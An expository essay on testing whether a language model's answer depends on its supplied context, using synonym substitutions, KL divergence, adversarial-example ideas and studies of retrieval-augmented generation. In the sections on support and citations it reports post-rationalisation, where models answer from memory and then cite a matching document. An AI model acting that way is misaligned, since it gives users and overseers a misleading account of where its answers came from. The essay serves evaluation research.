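# Replacing influential words with synonyms to test whether a language model's output depends on its context

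## What the test asks, and the ideas it uses

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. People often give one a text, such as a contract or a news article, and ask questions about it. The answer may come from that text, or it may come from what the model learned in training, in which case the text made little difference. To find out which, a tester can replace the words that most influence the answer with synonyms, ask the question again and see whether the answer stays the same. Jung (2024) suggested this use of synonyms in a blog post, *Evaluating LLMs (Part 2)*, though the techniques it relies on are older.

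Suppose the text is this notice: "The museum is shut on Tuesdays. Admission is free for pupils under 16." The question is whether you can visit on a Tuesday, and the correct answer is no. A tester could change the notice in several ways.

| Edit | Altered sentence | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "shut" to "closed" | The museum is closed on Tuesdays. | No |
| "pupils" to "irises" | Admission is free for irises under 16. | No |
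| "shut" to "open" | The museum is open on Tuesdays. | Yes |

"Closed" is a fair replacement because it is a synonym of "shut" in the sense used in this sentence (a matched-sense synonym). "Irises" relates to the wrong sense of "pupils", the part of the eye, and is a loose match even for that sense, since the iris is the ring around the pupil. This edit doesn't change the answer to the Tuesday question, but it would ruin the only sentence that answers a question about who gets in free. "Open" is not a synonym. It is a meaning-changing edit, because changing that one word also changes the correct answer.

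A model that reads the notice properly should therefore keep its answer after the first edit and change it after the last, so the tester has to know which sort of edit was made to interpret the result.

### From a question to probabilities

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In its example, the model takes "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the system picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and computes new probabilities for the next word.

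A language model answers a question by the same operation. Given "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" and a cue that an answer should follow, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" has been added, it gives "Darwin" a high probability. Training text contains many questions followed by answers, and developers then train the model on questions and instructions paired with suitable responses.

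A language model reads text in units called tokens, each a word or a piece of one. In English most tokens correspond roughly to words, but Jurafsky and Martin show a German sentence of 12 words that becomes 27 tokens. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) describes byte-pair encoding as the de facto standard for choosing tokens. It starts from single characters, finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often, makes that pair a new unit, and repeats. In the string "abcababc", an example from *Large Language Models* (2026), the pair "ab" occurs three times, more than any other, so it becomes a unit. The most common pair is then "ab" followed by "c", so "abc" becomes a unit too. Over a large body of text, the most frequent words become single tokens, while rarer words stay in pieces. The finished vocabulary typically holds between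 50,000 and 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

Replacing a word with a synonym can change the number of tokens in the input. "Shut" and "closed" are both common, and each is probably one token in most models, but a rare synonym may be split into two or three. A tester who scores tokens by their influence therefore has to decide how to combine the scores when a word has more than one token.

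The probability of a whole answer follows from the probabilities of its tokens. Write $q$ for the question, $c$ for the notice and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the answer. Then

$$p(y \mid q, c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid q, c, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

In words: multiply the probability of each token, given the question, the notice and the tokens of the answer already produced. The letter $c$ stands for the context, meaning the text that the model receives along with the question. (The textbook uses "context" more broadly, for everything that comes before the next token.)

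$c$ may have no effect on the model's answer even though it appears in the formula. If $p(y \mid q, c)$ were the same for every possible notice, the answer would not depend on the notice, even though the model had received it. The test probes this dependence by changing $c$ slightly while holding $q$ fixed.

### Where the context comes from, and what the model has without it

In the museum example a person typed in the notice. In many working systems a search program supplies it. The method goes by the name of retrieval-augmented generation, which it got from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Jurafsky and Martin give its basic form in three steps:

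1. A search component, the retriever, takes the user's question and returns the passages from some collection that seem most relevant.
2. The system writes a prompt (the full text that goes into the model) containing those passages, the question, and an instruction such as to answer on the basis of the texts.
3. The language model generates an answer from that prompt.

The sample question is "In what year did *The Magic Flute* premiere?" The retriever finds passages about the opera, and the model answers 1791, ideally citing the passage that gives the date.

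Lewis and colleagues' system retrieved text from Wikipedia, which was split into 21 million 100-word chunks. During training, it fetched the best five or ten chunks for each question and joined each one to the question as input for a model with 400 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The system computed the probabilities of an answer separately for each chunk, then combined them, giving more weight to the chunks that the retriever had scored as more relevant. The current textbook recipe instead puts all the chunks in one prompt.

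Documents can give a model information that was missing from its training, such as last week's events and, usually, a company's internal files or a patient's records. Models also state falsehoods confidently, and a trusted document should help with that. But in the basic version, nobody trains the model to use the supplied passages. Jurafsky and Martin say the designer provides them and hopes the model will identify which are useful.

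The output may instead come from the model's parametric memory, which is what the model learned in training and can state without any context. Lewis and colleagues used the term for the generating model's parameters, in contrast to the Wikipedia collection, which can be replaced without retraining. In one of their examples, the system drew on both to write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway that named two of his novels. One of the retrieved chunks of Wikipedia mentioned "The Sun Also Rises". The probabilities strongly favoured one document when the system began a novel's title, but no longer favoured any document for the rest of it. The researchers suspected that the model could finish the title on its own, so they gave the words "The Sun" to a version of the model with no documents, and it completed them to "The Sun Also Rises".

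So one answer can draw on the context for some tokens and on parametric memory for others. The museum notice was a convenient example because the museum had no name, so the model could recall little about it. If the notice had been about a famous museum whose closing day appears on thousands of web pages, a model could have answered "no" correctly without the notice. Changing "shut" to "closed" would then leave the answer the same, and the tester would not learn whether the model had used the notice.

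### Measuring a change in the answer

The simplest measurement is whether the answer is still "no" after the edit. This is crude in two ways. If the system picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, its answer can change from one run to the next without any edit, so the edit may not have caused a change. An edit can also shift the probabilities substantially without changing which answer is most likely.

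Comparing the probabilities themselves deals with both problems, at least where the tester can get at them. A common measure is the KL divergence (after the statisticians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler), which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another. For a distribution $P$ over answers before the edit and $Q$ after it,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \, \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

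For each answer, one divides the old probability by the new one and takes the logarithm, then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the answer's old probability. The average is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, with no upper limit.

Say that with the original notice the model gives "no" 0.9 and "yes" 0.1, and that after some edit it gives 0.6 and 0.4 (the figures are invented). Then

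$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = 0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226.$$

The most probable answer is "no" both times, so a tester who looked only at the answer would record no change. Conversely, if the probability of "no" falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the top answer switches, but the divergence is only about 0.0008. Whether an edit "changed the output" can therefore depend on which of the two measurements the researcher chose.

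The order of the two distributions also matters. Putting the altered notice's distribution first gives about 0.311 instead of 0.226, so two studies that both report "the KL divergence" may not be comparable until one knows which order each used. The sum has one term for every possible answer, so free text produces far too many terms to add up. A tester has to narrow the comparison, for instance to the first token of the answer or to a short list of candidate answers.

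### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model fail, although the model handles the original correctly. The idea became familiar through image recognition. A picture is a grid of numbers, and changing many of them very slightly can make the model label the picture differently, even though it looks the same to a person.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) explains why text is harder to alter slightly than an image. Words are discrete, so no word lies one per cent of the way from "shut" to "closed", whereas a pixel can become one per cent brighter. Standard attacks on images use the gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if each input number moved slightly. Words are not numbers, but models turn every token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and one can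 compute a gradient for those. However, a small step from the embedding of "shut" usually lands on a point that belongs to no word, and the nearest actual word may be an obvious change or fit the sentence badly.

A reader who compares two versions of a sentence can always find the word that differs, and one word can reverse the meaning, as "open" does in the notice. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore sets conditions that an edit must meet instead of requiring it to be invisible. Which conditions apply depends on the purpose. The paper illustrates four with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" The edit may have to preserve the meaning, which "a winter's day" does not. It may have to be grammatical, which rules out "Shall I compares thee". It may have to leave most of the characters unchanged. It may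 also have to look unmodified, which "Am I gonna compare thee" does not, because a reader would suspect tampering.

For the museum test, the condition on meaning matters most. An attacker trying to get a text past a human reviewer cares a great deal about whether it looks suspicious. A tester isn't trying to deceive anyone, so an odd-looking word is a problem only because the model may react to the oddness. But the tester does need the correct answer to stay the same. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, points out that in reading comprehension, a changed output is no longer an error if the edit changes the answer the model should give. A model that switches from "no" to "yes" when "shut" becomes "closed" has made a mistake, but the same switch is correct when "shut" becomes "open".

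Even a perfect synonym can change the right answer, depending on the question. Morris and colleagues imagine a task in which the model must classify a passage as modern or early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer. Likewise, if the question about the museum were which word the notice uses to say that nobody can get in, substituting "closed" would be as disruptive as substituting "open".

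### Which words, what replacements, and what the result proves

Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, divide token-modification attacks into four components: a goal that defines success, a set of permitted changes, a search method that determines the order in which to try them, and constraints that the altered text must satisfy to be valid. The synonym test uses most of these components, and it raises three questions.

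To choose which words to change, researchers estimate each token's salience, meaning how strongly it influences a given output, and work down the resulting list, which Roth and colleagues call an importance ranking. Choosing by eye is harder in a retrieved document, which may run to thousands of words, than in the notice, where "shut" plainly matters to the Tuesday question and "admission" does not. The words that matter to a human reader also may not be the ones that influence the model's output. Ranking takes more work than picking positions at random, so it is worth doing only if it gives better results.

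The tester also has to choose the replacements. "Closed" was easy to find by hand, but a program that replaces thousands of words needs a source of candidates and a way to reject unsuitable ones such as "irises" and "open". The program may be worse at distinguishing meanings than the model under test.

The literature on attacks is less helpful for interpreting the result, because an attacker needs only one altered text that makes the model fail. A tester has to explain the result whether or not the answer changes. If the answer changes after "shut" is replaced with "closed", the model may have depended on the particular word, or the replacement may have been worse than it looked. If the answer stays the same, the model may have used the meaning of the sentence, or it may not have needed the sentence at all.

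## The proposal to measure groundedness with altered contexts

Justin Jung's January 2024 post, *Evaluating LLMs (Part 2)*, is mostly about rewording whole passages. Jung mentions replacing influential words only once, in a sentence near the end, as a way to improve the method. The post is a proposal with no experiment, so readers have to judge it on its reasoning and on what later work has found about its parts.

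The method comes from contrastive learning, a way of training image models without labels. The model is adjusted to represent altered copies of a picture much like the original, and unrelated pictures differently. Jung cites SimCLR, a popular version from 2020. The training is meant to teach the model to extract what matters in a picture. In Jung's example, a model that can pick out an aeroplane against a blue sky should still be able to do so when the sky is purple.

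Jung alters contexts instead of pictures. The altered copies use different words but keep the information needed for the answer, as the altered pictures keep the aeroplane. One could make them by asking a language model to reword a sentence or paragraph without changing its meaning. Jung uses the copies to test a trained model, not to train one as in contrastive learning. If the answer depends on the information in the context, the model should give much the same answer for every copy.

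### What Jung means by grounded

Jung calls the part of a context from which a reasonable answer logically follows "causal information". In the museum notice, this is the statement that the museum is shut on Tuesdays. An output is grounded if it is a logical consequence of that information. A token can be highly salient without being part of the causal information. For example, a model might answer "no" because notices containing "admission" happened to appear with "no" in its training text. The word "admission" would then strongly influence the answer, even though nothing about Tuesdays follows from it.

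Read literally, the definition doesn't cover how the model reached its answer. "No" follows from the notice whether or not the model used the notice. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), which deals with systems that cite their sources, treats a causal relationship between the cited text and the answer as a fundamental condition of faithful attribution. Jung evidently wants something similar, because altering the text and checking whether the answer changes is a test of causal dependence. To fit that test, the definition has to require both that the answer follows from the information in the context and that the model produced it because of that information.

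Jung distinguishes four cases:

| Case | Original context | Altered contexts | Original answer | Jung's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has the information | Keep it | Rests on it | The answer follows from the copies too |
| 2 | Has the information | Keep it | Rests on something else | The answer does not follow from the copies |
| 3 | Has the information | Lose it | Either | The answer does not follow from the copies |
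| 4 | Lacks the information | Lack it too | Cannot be both reasonable and grounded | The answer does not follow from the copies |

An example of the last case is a question about chemistry with a document about politics. Jung expects the answer to stay the same after the rewording only in the first case, so an unchanged answer is the sign of groundedness. A changed answer could come from any of the other three cases. Jung accepts this, and asks testers to make sure that the context contains the information and that the reworded copies keep it.

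The argument is weakest in the second case. Jung has in mind an answer that depends on irrelevant tokens, which may be missing from the copies. But the second case also includes a model that answers from memory, and no rewording will change its answer. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) makes the general point that a constant output would appear perfectly stable, so a useful measurement must also respond to relevant evidence. In the museum example, the tester could also change "shut" to "open" and check that the answer changes.

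### The score on the museum notice

Write $x_0$ for the question, $c_0$ for the original context and $c_t$ for the copy that transformation $t$ produces, out of a set $T$ of transformations. Jung's measure is

$$\sum_{t \in T} \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(y \mid x_0, c_0) \,\|\, p(y \mid x_0, c_t)\,\big].$$

For each copy, the tester computes how far the distribution over answers has moved from the original, then adds up the results. A low total is supposed to mean that the answer is grounded. Jung describes this as an average, but the formula is a sum. The sum grows with the number of copies, so the tester should divide by that number before comparing two contexts.

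Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 with the original notice, and a rewording program produces three versions of the first sentence. All the probabilities here are invented.

| Altered sentence | "No" | "Yes" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum is closed on Tuesdays. | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| The museum does not open on Tuesdays. | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.011 |
| The museum shuts early on Tuesdays. | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.146 |

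The average is 0.386, and nearly all of it comes from the last sentence, which is a bad rewording. If the museum shuts early, it is open for part of the day, so the model was right to switch to "yes". Without that sentence, the average would be 0.006.

Suppose a second model relies on the particular word "shut". It also starts at 0.9, but falls to 0.5 on "closed" and 0.6 on "does not open". Both rewordings are good, and they give it an average of 0.297. The first model handled every version correctly, yet it scores worse than the second because one of its rewordings was bad.

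Jung chose KL divergence over cross-entropy, which earlier work on images had used to compare altered copies. The two are related by

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = H(P, Q) - H(P),$$

where $H(P,Q)$ is the cross-entropy and $H(P)$ the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the original distribution is. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 the entropy is 0.325. Cross-entropy would therefore give 0.325 to a copy that left the answer exactly as it was, simply because the model was a little unsure to begin with. Subtracting the entropy brings this to zero. The post has a plus sign in the identity, which must be a slip, since an unchanged answer would then score 0.650. The slip doesn't affect the measure itself.

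There is also a simpler version. The tester takes the answer that the model gave to the original notice and computes its probability given each altered notice. For "no" in the table these are 0.88, 0.85 and 0.20. This works for free text too, because the tester scores only one answer. But a long answer has a low probability even with the original context, since its probability is a product of many factors. It makes more sense to look at the drop,

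$$\log p(y_0 \mid x_0, c_0) - \log p(y_0 \mid x_0, c_t),$$

where $y_0$ is the original answer. If the model draws $y_0$ at random from its original distribution, the expected value of this drop is exactly the KL divergence. A tester who samples several answers and averages their drops can therefore estimate the full measure without listing all the answers.

### The suggestion about salient tokens

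A general rewording may leave the most influential word unchanged. It might turn the notice into "On Tuesdays the museum is shut", and a model that relies too heavily on "shut" would pass. In the closing section, Jung therefore considers choosing the altered contexts deliberately. Building on work that measures salience, one might try "imputing highly salient tokens with logical synonyms to 'adversarially' generate augmentations", where imputing means filling in, to find out whether the output is causally related to the altered context.

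Jung doesn't specify how to measure salience, where the synonyms should come from, or how to check that an alteration preserves the logical meaning. The premises explain why these gaps matter more for this version than for general rewording.

### Whether a model recovers its answer after a rewording

Jung explicitly assumes that if the output follows from an altered context, the model should recover the distribution it had with the original. The evidence on this is mixed. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1 919 medical questions, each with a description of a patient. The model changed its answer 14.1 per cent of the time when they automatically paraphrased one sentence in each prompt, and 14.9 per cent of the time when they swapped the patient's gender instead. The difference was not statistically significant.

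Under Jung's measure, many of those changes after a paraphrase would count against groundedness. But a model can use the facts about a patient and still be sensitive to their wording. Some of the changes may also come from random token sampling.

Other results are more favourable. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* found that its estimates were largely stable under ordinary paraphrases but changed when the evidence was moved to a different place in the prompt. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded prompts that asked models what to deal with first, and found no statistically reliable shift in the overall rate of one kind of choice across four models. Individual answers may still have changed, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall rate.

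So the divergence should be compared with a baseline above zero. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing an edit's effect with that of a harmless paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens. When they applied this method to an earlier study, which had reported that medical models were sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style, only 5 of 120 tests reached statistical significance. A tester using Jung's score would need a similar comparison before calling an answer ungrounded.

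### Bad rewordings and the proposed weight

Jung expects some copies to lose the needed information and proposes to "average over" them, assuming that most copies keep it. But averaging doesn't remove the bad copies' contribution. Suppose that five per cent of copies are as bad as "shuts early". They add about 0.057 to the average, while the good copies together add 0.006. Making more copies gives a steadier average, but it settles near 0.063, ten times the contribution of the good copies.

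The problem is worse because KL divergence has no upper limit. If the probability of "no" had fallen to 0.001 on the bad sentence, that one term would have been about 5.9. Yang and colleagues also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit because it compares each distribution with the average of the two. With it, one very bad copy could distort the result only by a limited amount, though a bias would remain.

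*When Protection Overrides Consequences* offers some evidence that bad rewordings are rare. The model Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 prompts, and two judges screened the results for equivalent meaning, preserved constraints, natural English and a real change of wording. The final comparison covered 262. The researchers also read 50 of the rewordings and found none that changed the meaning. But if six per cent of rewordings did change the meaning, a random sample of 50 would still contain none about one time in twenty. Six per cent would be enough to swamp the score in the museum example.

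In a long document, many bad rewordings would do no harm because, like "irises" in the museum notice, they would be in sentences unrelated to the question. Targeting salient tokens removes this protection because it replaces the words that influence the answer most, so a bad synonym is more likely to change what the right answer is. If the tester then keeps only the substitutions that changed the output, bad synonyms will tend to make up a larger share of those that remain. Averaging works only if bad copies are rare and their selection doesn't depend on the output, and the closing suggestion puts both conditions at risk.

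Jung noticed that the copies should not all count equally, and proposes to multiply each copy's divergence by a weight,

$$w_t = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(y_t \mid x_0, c_t) \,\|\, p(y_t \mid x_0, c_0)\,\big],$$

where $y_t$ is the output that the model generates from the altered context. The reasoning is that when a copy has lost the information, its output no longer has a causal relation to the original context, and the copy should count for less. But the weight has the opposite effect. It is small when the output distributions agree and grows as they diverge. For the three museum sentences it comes to 0.002, 0.012 and 1.363, so the bad rewording gets more than a hundred times the weight of either good one. The weighted average is 1.134, against 0.386 without weights.

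Reversing the weight so that copies with a large divergence count for little would discount "shuts early", but it would also discount the copies that expose an ungrounded answer. Suppose that, for the model that relies on the word "shut", the probability of the answer falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the context says "closed" instead. Its two distributions are then identical to those of the good model before and after "shuts early". A weight computed from the distributions alone therefore can't distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the rewording. To tell them apart, the tester needs to examine the altered text.

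### Later measures that share part of the design

Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, examined the altered text using metamorphic testing, a kind of software testing in which the tester states in advance how a given change in the input should affect the output. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists many such rules, including several under which the output should stay equivalent after a synonym substitution and some under which it should differ after an antonym substitution.

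Kim and colleagues tested systems that answer from retrieved documents. They first kept only the questions that the model, over ten runs, consistently got wrong without the document and right with it. This largely excludes answers from memory. They then altered the documents or the retrieval settings, and had a second language model judge whether the evidence needed for the answer was still intact. If it was, the answer had to stay equivalent to the original. Otherwise, the answer had to change or the system had to decline to answer.

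The study covered 28,500 altered versions across five datasets, and the average violation rate ranged from 4.9 to 10.2 per cent. Typing errors in the retrieved text led to violations in 1.9 to 9.7 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, and adding a passage that contradicted the evidence led to violations in 18.0 to 27.0 per cent. None of the 11 kinds of alteration replaced words with synonyms, so the study didn't measure how often replacing a salient word with a synonym would change an answer. A synonym test could also use the filter and the check on each copy, which address the memory problem and the bad rewordings more directly than averaging does.

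Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compare output distributions much as Jung does, but they add a neutral sentence before the question instead of rewording it. For instance, they added a remark about tourists at an ancient castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They drew 30 answers under each condition and measured how far the distribution moved. Correct answers tended to have smaller shifts. On a set of arithmetic problems the AUC was 0.917, meaning that a randomly chosen correct answer scored better than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On high-school statistics the AUC was only 0.597.

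They also tried rewording the prompt and checking whether the answers agreed. That gave 0.841 and 0.547, and on all six of their benchmarks it did slightly worse than repeating the question unchanged. This counts against the idea that rewording reveals more than ordinary sampling does. But the result concerns whether answers are correct rather than whether they rest on a document, and the rewording method counted agreement between answers instead of measuring a distance between distributions.

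Rewording can also affect a model's answer when the reworded copies appear together. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models documents that contradicted the answers they would otherwise have given. DeepSeek-R1-8B changed its answer in 67.6 per cent of cases when the documents were distinct and in 76.5 per cent when they were rewordings of a single document. Jung's procedure avoids this effect by giving the model one copy at a time.

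Another group of methods removes text instead of rewording it. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) is close to the suggestion about salient tokens. It compares how a model responds to small perturbations before and after an influential keyword is removed, and trains a classifier on these responses to predict whether the original answer was correct. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) describes a 2024 measure that takes the KL divergence between the model's answer distributions with and without the context.

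Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *ConSens*, made a groundedness score from the same contrast. They take a finished answer and compute its perplexity, a measure of how surprising its words are to a model, once with the context ($P_C$) and once without ($P_E$). They leave out words that also appear in the question and function words such as "the". Their formula simplifies to

$$\frac{P_E - P_C}{P_E + P_C},$$

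which is near 1 when the context makes the answer much less surprising. In their example, the answer is that David Baker is a biochemist and computational biologist. A context about his work on proteins gives 0.91, an irrelevant sentence gives −0.10, and a context about a footballer of the same name gives −0.94. The score separated answers written with a context from answers written without it with an AUC of 0.92. When they deleted the two sentences that a question was about, it distinguished the full context from the incomplete one with an AUC of 0.93.

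Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, computed these scores, although other models had written the answers. The scores therefore show that the context makes an answer more predictable to a model that did not write it, which is indirect evidence about whether the model that wrote it relied on the context. The same is true of the scores in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026), which scored each sentence of an answer separately with the full context, with no context, and with each passage removed in turn. On a benchmark in which people had marked the unsupported sentences, comparing full context with no context gave an AUC of 0.717 to 0.745 across six scoring models. A language model acting as judge was more accurate but used about 47 times as much computation as the smallest scoring model.

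Bouke notes that removing a passage also shortens the text and shifts the position of what follows, so part of the measured change may have nothing to do with the lost information. Jung's approach, rewording, mostly avoids this problem. The model's memory distorts the results of both methods, in opposite directions. Bouke's signal was weakest on short-answer questions, where the scoring model could answer without the passage. Removing the passage then made little difference, so a supported sentence could look unsupported, whereas under rewording an answer from memory looks grounded.

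## Dependence on a word, on a meaning, or on the context at all

An answer depends causally on a feature of the context if it would have been different had that feature been different. To show this, a tester has to run the model again with that feature changed and the rest of the input left alone. What the result shows depends on what the tester changed. Someone who claims that an answer "depends on the context" may mean that it depends on a particular word, on the meaning that word conveys, or on the context at all.

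The model's answer about the museum depends on the notice's wording if replacing "shut" with "closed" changes the answer. It depends on the notice's meaning if a notice with a different meaning, such as the one with "open", changes the answer. It depends on the notice being present if deleting the notice changes the answer.

An answer can depend on the context in one of these ways but not the others. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites an earlier study of six models. In over 60 per cent of cases in that study, adding a text made a model disregard an answer that it gave correctly without one, whether or not the text was relevant. When the text was irrelevant, such as a passage about medieval poetry before a question about a film, the answer depended on the presence of a context but not on any information in it.

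Wording and meaning are harder to separate, because changing a sentence's meaning requires changing its words. A model that switches from "no" to "yes" when "open" replaces "shut" may have followed the new meaning, or it may react to any replacement of "shut". The switch is good evidence that the model followed the meaning only if it still answers "no" when "closed" replaces "shut".

### Support without dependence

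Whether the context supports the answer is a separate question from whether the answer depends on the context. Under the usual test, given in a lecture at Stanford, a statement is attributable to some evidence if a human reader would agree that it is true "according to" that evidence. A reader can apply this test by comparing the answer with the context, without knowing how the model reached the answer.

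*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* therefore sets three conditions for a faithful citation: the system must have retrieved the cited document, the document must support the statement, and the causal condition mentioned earlier must hold. Suppose the question is about Germany's capital and one document names Berlin. A model that used the document and a model that drew the answer from its training, then looked for a document to match, could produce the same sentence with the same citation. The paper calls the second case post-rationalisation, and up to 57 per cent of the citations in its experiment were of this kind.

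Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, looked for the same behaviour by editing the retrieved passages. They chose a value, such as a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages, replaced it with a false value throughout the passages, and asked again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. They discarded answers that contained both values or neither. Across six fairly small open models, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of those claims had a citation, a rate similar to that for claims taken from the passages.

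The same study used a standard program that judges whether a passage entails a statement to look for claims the model had made from memory, but the program did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That explains why, when the passages are intact, checking whether they support an answer can't show where the answer came from. But the program was given edited passages that no longer contained the value in the answer. A good checker should have detected the mismatch, so part of the failure must lie with the program.

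### The memory objection

Suppose the context is "Australia chose Canberra as its capital in 1908" and the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" Model A answers from what it learned in training and doesn't use the passage. Model B also learned the capital in training, but it uses the passage when there is one. The invented figures below show the probability each model gives to "Canberra".

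| Passage | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Australia chose Canberra as its capital in 1908. | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Australia selected Canberra as its capital in 1908. | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Australia picked Canberra as its capital in 1908. | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Australia chose Ballarat as its capital in 1908. | 0.98 | 0.04 |

On the two synonym edits, the average KL divergence (with all answers other than "Canberra" grouped together) is zero for Model A and about 0.004 for Model B. Model A, which ignored the passage, therefore gets a perfect score and beats Model B, which read it. This is the weakness noted earlier in the second case of *Evaluating LLMs (Part 2)*, and adding more synonyms would not remove it.

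Targeting the most influential words does not help either. For Model A, no word in the passage has any influence, so the importance ranking is arbitrary. For Model B, the most influential word is probably "Canberra", and a city's name has no synonym. The tester has to replace lower-ranked words, such as "chose" or "capital", and leave the word that supplies the answer unchanged.

A tester might instead ask the question without the passage. If the model still answers "Canberra", it can answer from memory. But Model B would also answer "Canberra" without the passage, so this doesn't show which source the model used when it had both. Abbas and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared ten methods of detecting answers from memory. The best methods, which compared the model's probabilities at the disputed token with and without the passages, had an average AUC of 0.79. Abbas and colleagues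 judged this too inaccurate to act on, because the comparison measures what the model had memorized rather than what it used.

Model B's answer has two causes, the passage and the model's memory, and either would have been enough. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Deleting the passage doesn't change the answer, because the model can still answer from memory. Changing the passage to name Ballarat does change it, because the model follows the passage when the two conflict. So the answer depends on what the passage says but not on whether the passage is present. A claim about causal dependence is incomplete unless it specifies what the tester changed and what replaced it.

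### Pairing each synonym with a change of meaning

The Ballarat sentence immediately distinguishes the two models, which suggests the standard reply to the memory objection. The tester makes two altered copies, one with a synonym and one with an edit that changes the meaning, and looks at both results, which can combine in four ways.

| Synonym edit | Meaning-changing edit | What the pair supports | Other explanations |
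|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Changed | The answer depends on what the text says and not on the word replaced | It may still depend on other words |
| Stable | Stable | The answer does not depend on the edited fact, and may come from memory | The text states the fact elsewhere, or the model rejected the false version |
| Changed | Changed | The answer depends on the wording, and perhaps on the meaning too | The synonym was bad, or the answer varies between runs |
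| Changed | Stable | The wording disturbs the answer, but the model does not follow the text | The synonym was bad, or the answer varies between runs |

Model B falls in the first row and Model A in the second. A synonym test alone can't tell these rows apart.

The criterion for a changed output should be stricter for the meaning-changing edit than for the synonym. If the edited passage names Ballarat and the model switches from "Canberra" to "Sydney", the edit had an effect, but the model didn't follow the text. The tester therefore needs to work out the new correct answer in advance and check for it. Where possible, the tester should also make both edits to the same word, as with "closed" and "open". Otherwise the results may differ because one word mattered more than the other, rather than because only one edit kept the meaning.

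### How often models follow a text that contradicts them

The second row matters in practice only if models often keep their memorised answer when the text contradicts it. Published rates vary widely. Jeripity Venkata compares a 2021 study, in which models kept the memorised answer about 47 per cent of the time, with a 2024 study, in which they followed the false text about 96 per cent of the time. The 2021 researchers replaced a name in an existing passage, so other details still fitted the old name. The 2024 researchers used fluent passages written to support the false answer. Jeripity Venkata thinks this difference explains the gap but doesn't test the explanation directly. If it is right, testers should be careful about swapping a single name, which is the easiest way to make a meaning-changing edit.

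In Jeripity Venkata's own experiment, five models answered 450 questions, mostly about who directed, wrote or created something. Each question came with a sentence giving a false answer. In one condition, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, it had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. For 100 of the questions, the prompt instead told the model to use its own knowledge and not the sentence. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

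| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed the false sentence every time. The result of a paired test therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. A tester who adds "use only this document" to make the test cleaner may make every model look grounded, including models that would ignore the document in the real system.

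Well-known facts were harder to override. After giving its own answer, Llama switched to the false one for 85 per cent of the most obscure subjects but only 54 per cent of the most famous, as measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. Claude's rate fell from 95 to 72 per cent, while Gemini's hardly changed. Australia's capital is well known, so an answer about it is among the harder ones to override.

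The high rates in the first column need some qualification. Without a document, the models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct memory that conflicted with the false sentence. Even so, for the most famous subjects, all the models except Llama followed the sentence at least 94 per cent of the time. A single confident sentence is also easier to follow than a retrieved document of several pages.

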